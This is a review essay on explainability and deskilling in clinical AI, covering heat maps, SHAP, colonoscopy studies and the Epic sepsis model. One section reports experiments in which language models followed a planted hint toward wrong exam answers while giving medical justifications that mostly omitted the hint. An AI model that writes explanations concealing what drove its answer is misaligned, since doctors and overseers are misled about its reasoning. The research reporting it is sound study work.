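**Heat maps** colour the parts of an image that most influenced a prediction. Grad-CAM, a common method, calculates how much the score for a diagnosis would change if each pattern detected by a neural network were slightly stronger, then colours the regions where the influential patterns appear. *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Models for Estimating Breslow Thickness from Dermoscopic Images*, a review of software for melanoma, notes that such maps can reveal whether a network relies on irrelevant features. But a patch of colour over the lower lung shows only where the network found something. A doctor who expects pneumonia will probably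 assume that the network detected pneumonia, though it may have responded to a scar or a wire. According to *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision*, Grad-CAM often highlights broad regions instead of precise structures, and some other kinds of map change substantially after tiny alterations to the image.

**Feature weights** divide a score among the inputs. LIME, a popular method, runs the model on many slightly altered copies of a patient's data and fits a simple formula to the results. Another method, SHAP, uses a rule from game theory for sharing a payout among players who earned it together.

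Suppose the sepsis software uses only pulse and temperature, and gives an average patient a score of 0.20. This patient's fast pulse alone would raise the score to 0.40, her temperature alone to 0.30, and both together to 0.63. The pulse adds 0.20 if SHAP counts it first and 0.33 if SHAP counts it second. SHAP averages the two amounts to give the pulse a weight of 0.265. The temperature adds 0.10 if counted first and 0.23 if counted second, so its weight is 0.165. The two weights add up to 0.43, the difference between 0.20 and 0.63.

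These weights would help the doctor in the sepsis example, because she suspects that pain explains the pulse and can now see that the pulse contributed most to the score. They would mislead a doctor who read "fast pulse: largest contribution" as medical evidence of sepsis, because the weight describes only the software's behaviour. The weights also don't show what the score would be without the fast pulse. Subtracting the pulse's share from 0.63 gives 0.365, but the software would output 0.30. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, warn that such methods identify influential inputs but not what the model has learned about them, which can create the illusion that it reasons as a person would.

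**Written reasoning** from a language model can set out, step by step, why a diagnosis fits. Of the three kinds of explanation, it looks most like one a colleague would give. However, the model generates this reasoning the same way it generates any other text. The steps may guide it to the answer, or it might have given the same answer whatever steps it wrote.

### Tests of written reasoning

Researchers test faithfulness by changing something and checking whether the answer and the explanation change accordingly. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) compared each concept's actual effect on a model's answers to medical exam questions with the effect that the model's explanations implied. A perfect match would score 1. GPT-3.5 scored 0.50 across the questions, with a plausible range of 0.18 to 0.77. On one sample question, GPT-4o scored 0.13 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored −0.27, meaning that Claude's explanations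 tended to stress the concepts that mattered less.

Afolabi and colleagues tested three later models, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 100 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. The models answered 86% to 92% of the unaltered questions correctly. The researchers then added a line to each question stating that a wrong option was correct.

| Model | Chose the wrong option named in the hint | Mentioned the hint in its explanation |
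|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | Almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | Almost never |

A doctor reading most of these explanations would find medical reasons for an answer the model had given because of the hint. Real records rarely contain such a blunt instruction, but they do contain colleagues' provisional diagnoses. A model summarising the sepsis patient's record could take "suspected sepsis" as a hint and then justify it from her pulse and temperature. The experiment did not test such subtle cues. It did test whether models would favour option B after seeing examples in which B was always correct. They did not, although older models had.

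In another test, Afolabi and colleagues asked each model to quote the part of the question that supported each step of its reasoning. When they blanked out the quoted passages one at a time, the answer changed in only about 10% of cases. This is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness, because a case description usually contains several clues to the same diagnosis. A doctor who cites a fever, a cough and a shadow on the X-ray would still diagnose pneumonia if the description left out the fever.

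*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested how AI models respond to medically meaningful changes in exam questions, such as swapping "mild" for "severe" or reversing a negative finding. In one example, the researchers changed a question about preventing acute mountain sickness to ask about chronic mountain sickness. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, still reasoned about the acute form and gave the same answer. Across 11 open models, the reasoning did not mention the change and the answer stayed the same in 72.9% of tests. This figure ranged from 26% to 96% between models, so a hospital cannot assume that one model's result applies to another.

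A sound explanation can leave out a detail that makes no difference, so the 72.9% is not a rate of false explanations. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the altered questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, so the models were usually right not to change it. A more troubling result from the same audit is that the models' accuracy barely changed when the researchers damaged the written reasoning, for instance by deleting steps or replacing key words. The models still had the question and may have worked out the answer again, but a doctor cannot assume that an answer depended on the reasoning printed above it. Most of the 11 models were far smaller than today's best.

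Researchers also disagree about what counts as an unfaithful explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites a rebuttal whose title says that a chain of thought "can be faithful without hint verbalization". A model might mention most of what influenced it and omit one factor, as doctors do when they explain a diagnosis without mentioning that a colleague suggested it. This is a reasonable objection to calling the whole explanation false, but the omitted factor may be the one a doctor needs to know about to catch a mistake.

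### Explanations in experiments with clinicians

A faithful explanation can still fail if the clinician does not recognise what it reveals. The best-known demonstration is *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), the experiment in which a biased model made clinicians less accurate. It involved 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each assessed nine written cases of acute respiratory failure and judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. About half saw the model's prediction without an explanation, and the rest also saw an explanatory heat map of the chest X-ray.

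The researchers had deliberately built flaws into some of the models. One gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over, and its heat maps highlighted low bone density, a sign of age that has nothing to do with pneumonia. The heat maps therefore revealed the flaw, but they did not help clinicians recover from the drop in accuracy. With a reasonably accurate model, clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points with heat maps and by 2.9 points without them. Medical Xpress' *Study finds clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* (2023) quotes Jabbour's view that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and "what the explanation is communicating". A clinician who doesn't know that a model can take shortcuts may see a highlighted bone and think the map is just imprecise.

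Visual explanations do better when the advice is correct. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave doctors correct diagnoses for chest X-rays, with or without marks showing where the abnormality was. The marks raised the accuracy of non-specialists (internal and emergency physicians) by 5.7 percentage points. Radiologists gained 3.4 points, which was not statistically significant, perhaps because they were already accurate and had little room to improve. Because all the advice was correct, the experiment cannot show whether marks help doctors reject an error. A mark in the wrong place might make an error more convincing.

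Fluent explanations can make people, at least those without medical training, more likely to follow an AI when it is wrong. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 members of the public to distinguish melanoma from harmless moles. All of them received an AI prediction, and some also saw a heat map, similar images or an explanation written by a language model. When the prediction was right, accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points with the written explanation and 8.6 with the prediction alone. When it was wrong, accuracy fell by 21.1 points with the written explanation and 14.6 with the prediction alone.

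An image classifier made the predictions, and a separate language model explained them. When the classifier misclassified a harmless mole as melanoma, the language model's explanation was that one half of the mole did not match the other. This was roughly true, which made it a persuasive argument for the wrong answer. Hospitals should therefore ask vendors whether the same system makes the prediction and writes the explanation.

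The same study tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task, naming skin diseases from photographs, and wrong advice hardly affected their accuracy. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the version that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026, describes this as a "firewall" of expertise. The evidence for a firewall is thin, because the physicians' unaided first diagnosis was correct only 11.5% of the time, so they usually had no correct answer to abandon. Across all cases, written explanations helped physicians less than any other format, though the differences between formats were not statistically significant.

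The comparison with medical students, who seemed to defer more than the physicians, has a similar problem. Xu and colleagues classified participants as deferential if they were right only when the AI was right. But if the AI gave wrong advice in two cases, a physician who ignored it completely and was right 11.5% of the time would have a 78% chance of getting both wrong, and would probably count as deferential. A better measure would be how often doctors adopted the AI's particular mistake.

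In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of its five most likely diagnoses, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

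| What radiologists saw | GPT-4's own accuracy | Followed it when it was right | Followed it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% for its first choice | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation was correct. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points above the control group and 7.2 points above the group that saw only a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify the model's errors. The comparison with the list supports this, but radiologists followed wrong answers about as often with the reasoning as with a bare diagnosis. They seem to have outperformed the bare-diagnosis group mostly because they accepted correct answers more often and were given better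 answers.

Step-by-step reasoning still did better after the researchers adjusted for whether GPT-4 was correct. However, it gave no significant benefit when they kept only the cases in which the three formats were all right or all wrong. The figures for wrong answers are also rough, because GPT-4 made only four mistakes with step-by-step reasoning, five with the diagnosis alone and seven with the list.

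Citations differ from the other explanations because a doctor can check them against something outside the model. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 dermatology physicians answer questions alone and then again after seeing an AI answer with sources. The physicians also rated whether each source supported the answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when physicians who had first answered correctly saw a wrong AI answer, they kept their own in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the sources supported the AI's answer, and in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did.

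The researchers did not assign the supportive citations at random, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference. A physician who was already unsure of her answer may have been more inclined to see support for the alternative, and the questions with misleading sources may have been harder. Giving the sources some weight was also sensible, because on 192 questions that three physicians rated, the AI was right 92.9% of the time when most raters found a supportive source and 65.8% when they did not. Those percentages imply about 24 wrong answers, 11 of which had apparent support, so a physician who used the sources as her only check would have missed nearly half of the errors.

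Other findings are more favourable to explanations. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reports that explanations often increased clinicians' trust in effective systems and reduced it in error-prone ones, though they occasionally made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, explanations of wrong predictions led some people who had been wrong on their own to reconsider and reach the right answer. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* found that explanations increased dermatologists' trust in the system and confidence in their own diagnoses, which is an improvement only if the system is reliable and the diagnoses are correct.

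### Explanation or validation

Some ethicists hold that doctors need explanations to stay in control and to obtain consent, since a doctor should be able to tell a patient why to take a drug. Omeljančiuk and colleagues list explainability as one requirement for control. *Designing AI tools to advance health equity* argues that explanations are especially important in poorer countries, where doctors often have no further test or specialist to check an output against.

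The opposing view is that doctors mainly need proof that a tool works and a list of the circumstances in which it fails. This view compares AI tools to drugs such as lithium, which doctors prescribe for bipolar disorder without fully understanding how it works. On this view, a persuasive explanation that does not reflect how the tool reached its output is worse than no explanation.

The experiments count against the idea that current explanations give doctors control at the bedside. Doctors often used explanations to accept good advice, but there is much weaker evidence that explanations helped them reject bad advice. Omeljančiuk and colleagues themselves cite research in which clinicians uncritically accepted an AI's agreement with their own mistaken assessment in an estimated 5% to 30% of decisions, and explanations did not meaningfully reduce the problem. The argument about poorer countries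 also has a problem, because a doctor with no other test needs an explanation most but is also the least able to discover that it is wrong.

A hospital could have found the flaw in Jabbour's biased model without any explanation if it had validated the model by comparing its accuracy in patients over and under 80. Heat maps might also have helped if an engineer had looked at hundreds of them together and noticed how often they highlighted the bones. An explanation that is of little use to a clinician with one patient can therefore still be valuable to someone testing the tool.

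But the comparison with lithium obscures the limits of validation. Lithium is the same substance in every hospital, whereas software can perform differently after an update or with a new scanner, so hospitals have to keep testing it. Publishing the results is not enough either, since the Danish physicians who read about urinary infections knew exactly how accurate their AI tool was and still gave its negative results too little weight.

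An error in one patient's data also cannot be detected from a tool's overall accuracy. Knowing how well the NarxCare score performed nationally would not have helped the woman with endometriosis whose score was raised by her pet's medication. She needed to know which prescriptions had raised it so that she could point out that one was for an animal. A list of the records behind a score is a modest explanation, but patients and doctors can check it against facts they know.

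The consent argument supports a similar compromise. Patients rarely need to know how software calculates a score, but they may want to know that AI contributed, how often it is wrong for people like them, and what the doctor thinks. If the doctor passes on made-up reasons that the software generated after calculating the score, the patient will be less well informed than if the doctor had admitted that she did not know the reasons.

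Validation is weakest for rare diseases because there are too few patients to test on. If a tool was right about 9 of the 10 test patients with a condition, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. A doctor who has rarely seen the disease can still read the cited sources, but a wrong answer may come with a source that seems to support it.

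## Studies of clinicians' skill after they have worked with AI

When a doctor can't tell from an explanation or a validation study whether a tool is right about a patient, she has to rely on her own judgement. Months of working with the tool may have changed that judgement.

In the earlier blood-clot example, a doctor who was right in 30 of her 40 overrides raised the number of correct answers from 900 to 920. If her skill declines until only 15 of the 40 are right, the total drops to 890. She still has the authority to override the AI, but patients would now do better if she never did. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026), a review for people who perform ultrasound scans, describes a similar danger in training. Someone who has only ever taken measurements with AI may lack the unaided skill to recognise when it is wrong.

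### Lost skill, lapsed attention and skill never gained

Much of the direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for polyps while slowly withdrawing it. Detection software draws a box around anything on the screen that resembles a polyp. An endoscopist who has used this software for two years might miss a polyp on a day when it is off.

An endoscopist who misses a polyp when the software is off may have looked at it and failed to recognise it, which would be a loss of skill. *Ontological deskilling* (2026) summarises the usual explanation, that clinicians who delegate a task to a machine get fewer chances to repeat it, correct their mistakes and consolidate what they know. Or she may still be able to recognise such a polyp but not have looked at that fold of the bowel, because she has got used to waiting for the software to mark polyps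 with a box. Both count as deskilling because both lower her unaided performance, and a detection rate cannot distinguish them. But her attention could return as soon as she remembered that the software was off, whereas a lost skill takes practice to recover.

A trainee who has always worked with the software may never have learned to find that kind of polyp. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (2026) credits Berzin and Topol with the terms "never-skilling" for this problem and "mis-skilling" for learning a tool's errors as if they were correct. The article adds that a consultant with decades of experience may be close to a beginner with a condition she has rarely seen, so her experience does not guarantee that she can judge a tool's advice about it.

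### A fall in detection at four Polish centres

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined records from four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021. The centres were taking part in a trial, so the software came on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others. The researchers could therefore compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it from about three months afterwards.

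The researchers measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancerous. Higher rates are associated with better protection against bowel cancer. The rate fell from 28.4% of 795 procedures to 22.4% of 648, and the true fall could plausibly be from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 28 years of experience.

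The size of the fall varied between centres, as the published counts show.

| Centre | Detection without AI, before | Detection without AI, after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% |

Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that the large falls at Centres 1 and 3 could be regression to the mean, the tendency for an unusually high or low result to be followed by one closer to the average. This may explain why Centre 3 fell further than Centre 2, but it does not easily explain the overall decline, because the two centres that started low should then have risen, and neither did.

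The detection rate on days when the software was on was 25.3%, also below the earlier 28.4%, which is harder to explain by a simple loss of unaided skill. Randomised trials have usually found that AI raises detection. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites an analysis of 44 trials in which the rate was 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without. If the Polish endoscopists had only become worse at spotting polyps on the screen, the software should have compensated when it was on. They may have become less thorough on all days, for instance by examining less of the bowel wall with the camera, which detection software cannot correct. Alternatively, something unrelated to AI may have lowered the rate in the later months, or the gap between 25.3% and 28.4% could be due to chance.

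Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, partway through the later period. The centres used the spare capacity for patients on their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The decline remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but the waiting-list patients may have differed in ways that were not recorded. For more than a third of the patients examined without AI, even the reason for the examination was missing from the records. Zhou adds that the study did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so readers cannot check whether they had begun to hurry.

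The decline also did not extend to advanced adenomas, the larger or more abnormal ones that are most likely to become cancer. The endoscopists found 0.062 of these per colonoscopy before the software arrived and 0.063 afterwards. Advanced adenomas are rare enough that the study could have missed a substantial change, but the recorded decline was mainly in the detection of less advanced ones.

If AI did cause the decline, lapsed attention is at least as plausible an explanation as lost skill. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when they used detection software, and another in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more favourable explanation, which they call skill reallocation, in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence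 in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the study it discusses. They suggest that endoscopists who trust the software to watch the screen may spend more effort on exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding what to do about each polyp. This is possible, but the Polish data show no compensating improvement. In reply to this and other letters, Budzyń and two of his co-authors wrote that they had designed the study "to generate hypotheses rather than to provide definitive conclusions".

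One of those hypotheses is that the trials which persuaded hospitals to buy the software exaggerated its benefit. The rate was 22.4% without AI and 25.3% with it, which looks like a benefit, but both figures are lower than the rate before AI was introduced. If using AI makes doctors worse at working without it, a trial in which they alternate between the two will exaggerate what the software adds. Zhou considers this hypothesis hard to support without knowing, for each trial, whether the doctors in the comparison group had also been using AI.

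### No clear change after removal in Norway

A Norwegian trial followed endoscopists before they had AI software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) report on 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 endoscopists at three clinics in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Mori also worked on the Polish study. Six of the endoscopists had performed more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and seven had performed between 100 and 1,000. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopists found at least one polyp of 5 mm or larger.

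| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the less experienced group while it was on but made no significant difference to the experienced group. After the software was removed, neither group's detection rate differed significantly from its rate at the start. Of the six experienced endoscopists, three found fewer polyps than before and three found more.

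The less experienced group seems to have kept about half of its gain, but much of that apparent gain arose because three of its seven endoscopists, who had found relatively few polyps from the beginning, performed only 56 of the group's 476 procedures in the last phase. Once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between endoscopists, the odds of finding a polyp were almost the same after the AI was removed as before it was introduced. The last phase came about 17 months after the first, on average. Doctors at that stage of their careers would normally be improving, so a stable rate could hide some loss of skill.

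### Whether the two studies conflict

The Polish and Norwegian studies measured different things. The Polish study counted laboratory-confirmed adenomas of any size. The Norwegian study counted polyps that the endoscopist judged to be at least 5 mm across, whether or not they were adenomas. Judging size by eye is imprecise, and the cut-off excludes the tiny polyps that an inattentive doctor might be most likely to miss. A decline in detection confined to small adenomas could therefore show up in the Polish measure but not in the Norwegian one.

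The studies also measured unaided work at different times: the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once doctors no longer have the software. If so, lapsed attention would be a better explanation than lost skill. The Polish study's timing is more relevant to most hospitals, because a hospital that buys such software usually keeps it, and its doctors work unaided only when the software fails or a room lacks it.

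The experienced Norwegians may also have depended less on the software. They found no more polyps with it than without it, and Pedersen and colleagues think that some may have been reluctant to use it effectively.

Statistical uncertainty narrows the disagreement further. For the experienced Norwegian endoscopists, the odds of finding a polyp after AI was removed were 0.93 times the odds before AI, and the true ratio could plausibly be from 0.76 to 1.12. Given a detection rate of 28.3% before AI, that range corresponds to a rate of about 23% to 31% after removal. The trial is therefore compatible with both a fall of about five percentage points and a small improvement.

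The corresponding ratio in the Polish study was 0.70, with a plausible range of 0.55 to 0.90. The two studies' ranges overlap between 0.76 and 0.90, so the true effect could be the same in both. A ratio of 0.8, for example, would lower the experienced Norwegians' rate from 28.3% to 24%. By a rough calculation from the published ranges, chance alone would produce a gap at least as wide as that between 0.70 and 0.93 about one time in 13.

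Pedersen and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a five-point rise while the software was on, not a fall after its removal. The experienced group still had about 1,050 procedures in each phase, enough to detect a lasting fall of six points about nine times in ten, but a fall of three points only about one time in three. These estimates ignore differences between endoscopists, which make the trial somewhat less sensitive. The Norwegian result is therefore fairly good evidence against a large, lasting loss in this group, but weak evidence against a small one.

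### Three years at a Japanese centre

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed a single centre in Japan from January 2021 to December 2023. Half of its endoscopy rooms had detection software, so doctors kept working both with and without it. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), the study covered 53 endoscopists. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. They tracked performance with a running tally of successes and failures, whose slope changes when performance changes lastingly.

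When working without AI, endoscopists who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the software arrived continued to improve, and those who had started below 25% showed no significant change. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), calls this reassuring but notes that the study took place at one centre, included no beginners and had developers of the software on the research team. The editorial is less reliable about the Polish study, as it describes the fall there as greatest among less experienced endoscopists, although all 19 were experienced.

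Three years is also long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons, as Pedersen and colleagues point out. If a doctor gained three percentage points with the software but would have gained six without it, the software slowed her improvement, yet her record would still show steady progress. Ruling this out would require a comparison with similar doctors who never used AI, and the Japanese study included no such group.

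Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, point out that doctors in the Japanese data found more advanced lesions when the software was off. They suspect that the software distracts doctors with trivial polyps, which would be a harm while AI is on, not a loss of skill when it is off. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura and colleagues give the counts: 31 invasive cancers without AI and 16 with it, and 79 high-grade adenomas without AI and 72 with it.

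Each group had 2,356 patients, and the counts of high-grade adenomas are nearly equal. The percentages in the reply, 4.6% and 3.0%, make the difference look larger, apparently because their denominator is not the number of patients. The difference in cancers is more striking, but those cancers averaged about 2 cm across, and Okumura and colleagues think it more likely that the two groups differed in some way that the matching missed. Patients were not randomly assigned to rooms, so the data cannot show whether this explanation is correct.

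### Trainees and other specialties

Commentators worry most about trainees, but in the one study that followed them into unaided practice, those who had trained with AI performed better than those who had not. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three endoscopists who had trained with detection software and three who had trained without it. After at least 500 supervised colonoscopies in training, each was assessed on the first 1,000 they performed independently, without AI. Those who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others, and sessile lesions, which are flatter and harder to see, in 12.5% compared with 7.1%. They also spent about a minute longer inspecting the bowel, perhaps because they had learned from frequent alerts during training to look carefully.

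This comparison is less secure than its 6,000 patients suggest, because only three people received each kind of training. Orzeszko and colleagues cite research in which trainees' detection rates ranged from 14% to 36%, so a five-point gap between two groups of three could easily reflect differences between the individual trainees. Randomised trials have not answered the question either. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* (2026) combines five of them, with 3,158 patients, and finds that AI improved detection while it was in use. It lists unaided performance after training as the priority for future research.

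Outside colonoscopy, direct evidence is scarce. Sánchez searched four databases in July and August 2026 for studies across medicine and counted only the Polish study as direct evidence on the retention of skill, though his review omits the Norwegian and Japanese studies. The experiments in which radiologists followed wrong suggestions on mammograms and pathology experts changed their estimates of tumour cells measured how people respond to advice in front of them, but did not test the same people unaided after months of use. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports no direct evidence of deskilling in ultrasound, and bases its concern on other kinds of imaging and on theory.

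A small trial in radiology does suggest that AI can teach. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* (2026) describes the trial, in which 12 residents learned to classify breast ultrasound images. Those who learned with software scored 52 on average, compared with 54 for those taught by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone. The software was used as a teaching aid, so the result may not carry over to ordinary work, where a resident who uses similar software to get through a busy list has less reason to work out the answer first.

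The claim that language models will keep trainees from learning rests mostly on opinion. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* (2026) warns that early-career doctors who over-rely on AI may not acquire essential skills, but it classifies itself as Level V, the lowest grade of medical evidence. In *Awareness, attitudes, and utilization of large language models among healthcare students* (2026), 65% of the students surveyed shared this concern. *Association between generative AI dependence and medical students’ clinical reasoning* (2026) looks for a statistical link between the two, but such a link cannot show whether dependence weakens reasoning or whether students who reason less well depend more on AI. A better test would randomly assign trainees to work with or without a model for a year and then examine all of them without one.

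### When a skill can safely lapse

Clinicians have let skills lapse before, as in Tanner's example of open abdominal surgery. Van de Sande and colleagues make a similar comparison with calculators and autopilots, and argue that a shift of skill becomes unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need when automation is absent, degraded or misleading. This principle is sensible, but it demands a lot of institutions.

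Patients must do at least as well with the tool as they did with skilled doctors who had no tool. In the Polish study, detection with the software was no better than in the months before it arrived. Doctors did better with the software only when compared with their own reduced performance on days without it. These figures therefore cannot justify letting the skill lapse, although an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre took the study to indicate that AI still finds more cancers overall, and imagined someone asking "who cares" about the doctors' skill if that is so.

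A hospital also needs a fallback for when the tool is unavailable. An endoscopy clinic can postpone most appointments if the software fails, but the doctor on the night shift has to treat a case of suspected sepsis without delay. The autopilot comparison is less reassuring here than van de Sande and colleagues intend, because on Air France Flight 447 the autopilot disconnected and the pilots then mishandled the aircraft. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and his co-authors cite aviation research in which heavy reliance on automation weakened pilots' manual flying.

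When clinicians have lost a skill, somebody must still be able to notice the tool's errors without it. This is easiest when the errors are obvious, as a person who can no longer do long division may still notice that a calculated dose is a hundred times too large. Nothing so obvious alerts a doctor to a missed polyp, and the patient may develop cancer years later. A hospital could monitor detection rates or have a second doctor repeat a sample of examinations, but the second doctor would need the skill that her colleagues had lost.

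A hospital could meet that last requirement without every doctor keeping every skill. The tracking condition applies to the whole arrangement, so it would be enough for a few specialists to remain good at unaided detection, test the software and teach others. The hospital would then have to be candid about its other doctors' skills. An endoscopist who can no longer judge unaided whether the software has missed something is not an effective check on it, and the hospital should not hold her responsible for errors that only the specialists could have found.

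## What records of tools in use show

A hospital that wants to know whether its doctors are still an effective check on a tool can start with the tool's logs. The software can record when each alert appeared, how long the window stayed open, and whether the clinician accepted or overrode the advice. The health record shows the orders that followed and what happened to the patient. Unlike the experiments, these records come from real patients and ordinary workloads.

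The share of advice that clinicians accept or override is the easiest figure to calculate from records of use, but it doesn't measure control. Suppose two doctors each receive 100 recommendations, 80 of them right, and each overrides 20, which gives both an acceptance rate of 80%. The first doctor overrides the 20 wrong ones, while the second overrides whichever ones interrupt him, so about 16 of his 20 overrides reject good advice.

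A very high override rate is just as ambiguous. In the invented sepsis case, only one alert in ten was correct after the committee lowered the threshold. A doctor who overrode 90% of those alerts might be judging each patient well or closing nearly every alert unread.

To tell these doctors apart, someone has to review individual decisions against what the doctor could have known at the time. Timing can help, since a doctor who accepts an alert one second after it opens has probably not read it. But a doctor who leaves the alert open for five minutes may have been on the phone rather than reading it.

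### A sepsis model in hundreds of hospitals

Epic Systems, an American maker of health-record software, released a sepsis prediction model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it before independent evidence of serious weakness appeared. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) examined 38,455 hospital stays and found an area under the curve of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. This measure is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis higher than one who does not, so a coin toss would achieve 0.5. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and often raised false alarms, and that Epic disputed the study.

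Part of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to show when sepsis began.

The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) list this among the likely reasons for the model's poor performance. A doctor usually orders antibiotics because she already suspects an infection, so a high score could partly reflect her own suspicion.

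Later studies of the first model gave results that varied widely from place to place. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* gives a combined figure of 0.65, while *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites individual results ranging from 0.47 (slightly worse than chance) to 0.83. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis and more cancer patients. A good result at one hospital was therefore weak evidence of how well the model would work at another.

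Epic released a second version in 2022, which uses a different statistical method and lets each hospital tune the model on its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four American health systems, and it outperformed the first version at all four. The old model, running silently on the same patients, had areas under the curve between 0.65 and 0.84. The table gives the new model's results, with each threshold set to catch 60% of the sepsis cases the software could score.

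| Health system | Area under the curve | Threshold score | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch far fewer than 60% of its cases. Whoever sets the threshold needs local data, and a doctor who moves between two hospitals cannot assume that a score means the same thing in both.

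The new model also has weaknesses that the area under the curve does not measure. It cannot score patients reliably in their first hour without a blood count, and 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases had already met the criteria for sepsis by then. Wong and colleagues excluded those cases. With them included, the software would have flagged about 42 of every 100 Michigan patients with sepsis at the threshold in the table. False alarms also remain common. Across the four systems, staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. A hospital can suppress repeat alerts for eight hours, which reduces interruptions but does not make any alert more accurate.

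Accuracy figures from a tool in use can also be partly circular. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if she had signs of organ dysfunction and a clinician had ordered both cultures and antibiotics. When an alert prompts a doctor to accept a prepared set of orders containing both, the patient is more likely to meet the definition and the alert is more likely to count as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They found that recorded sepsis rates did not rise after the new version arrived, which is some reassurance. But the old version had been producing alerts at the same hospitals for years, so the comparison cannot show what the rates would have been without any alerts.

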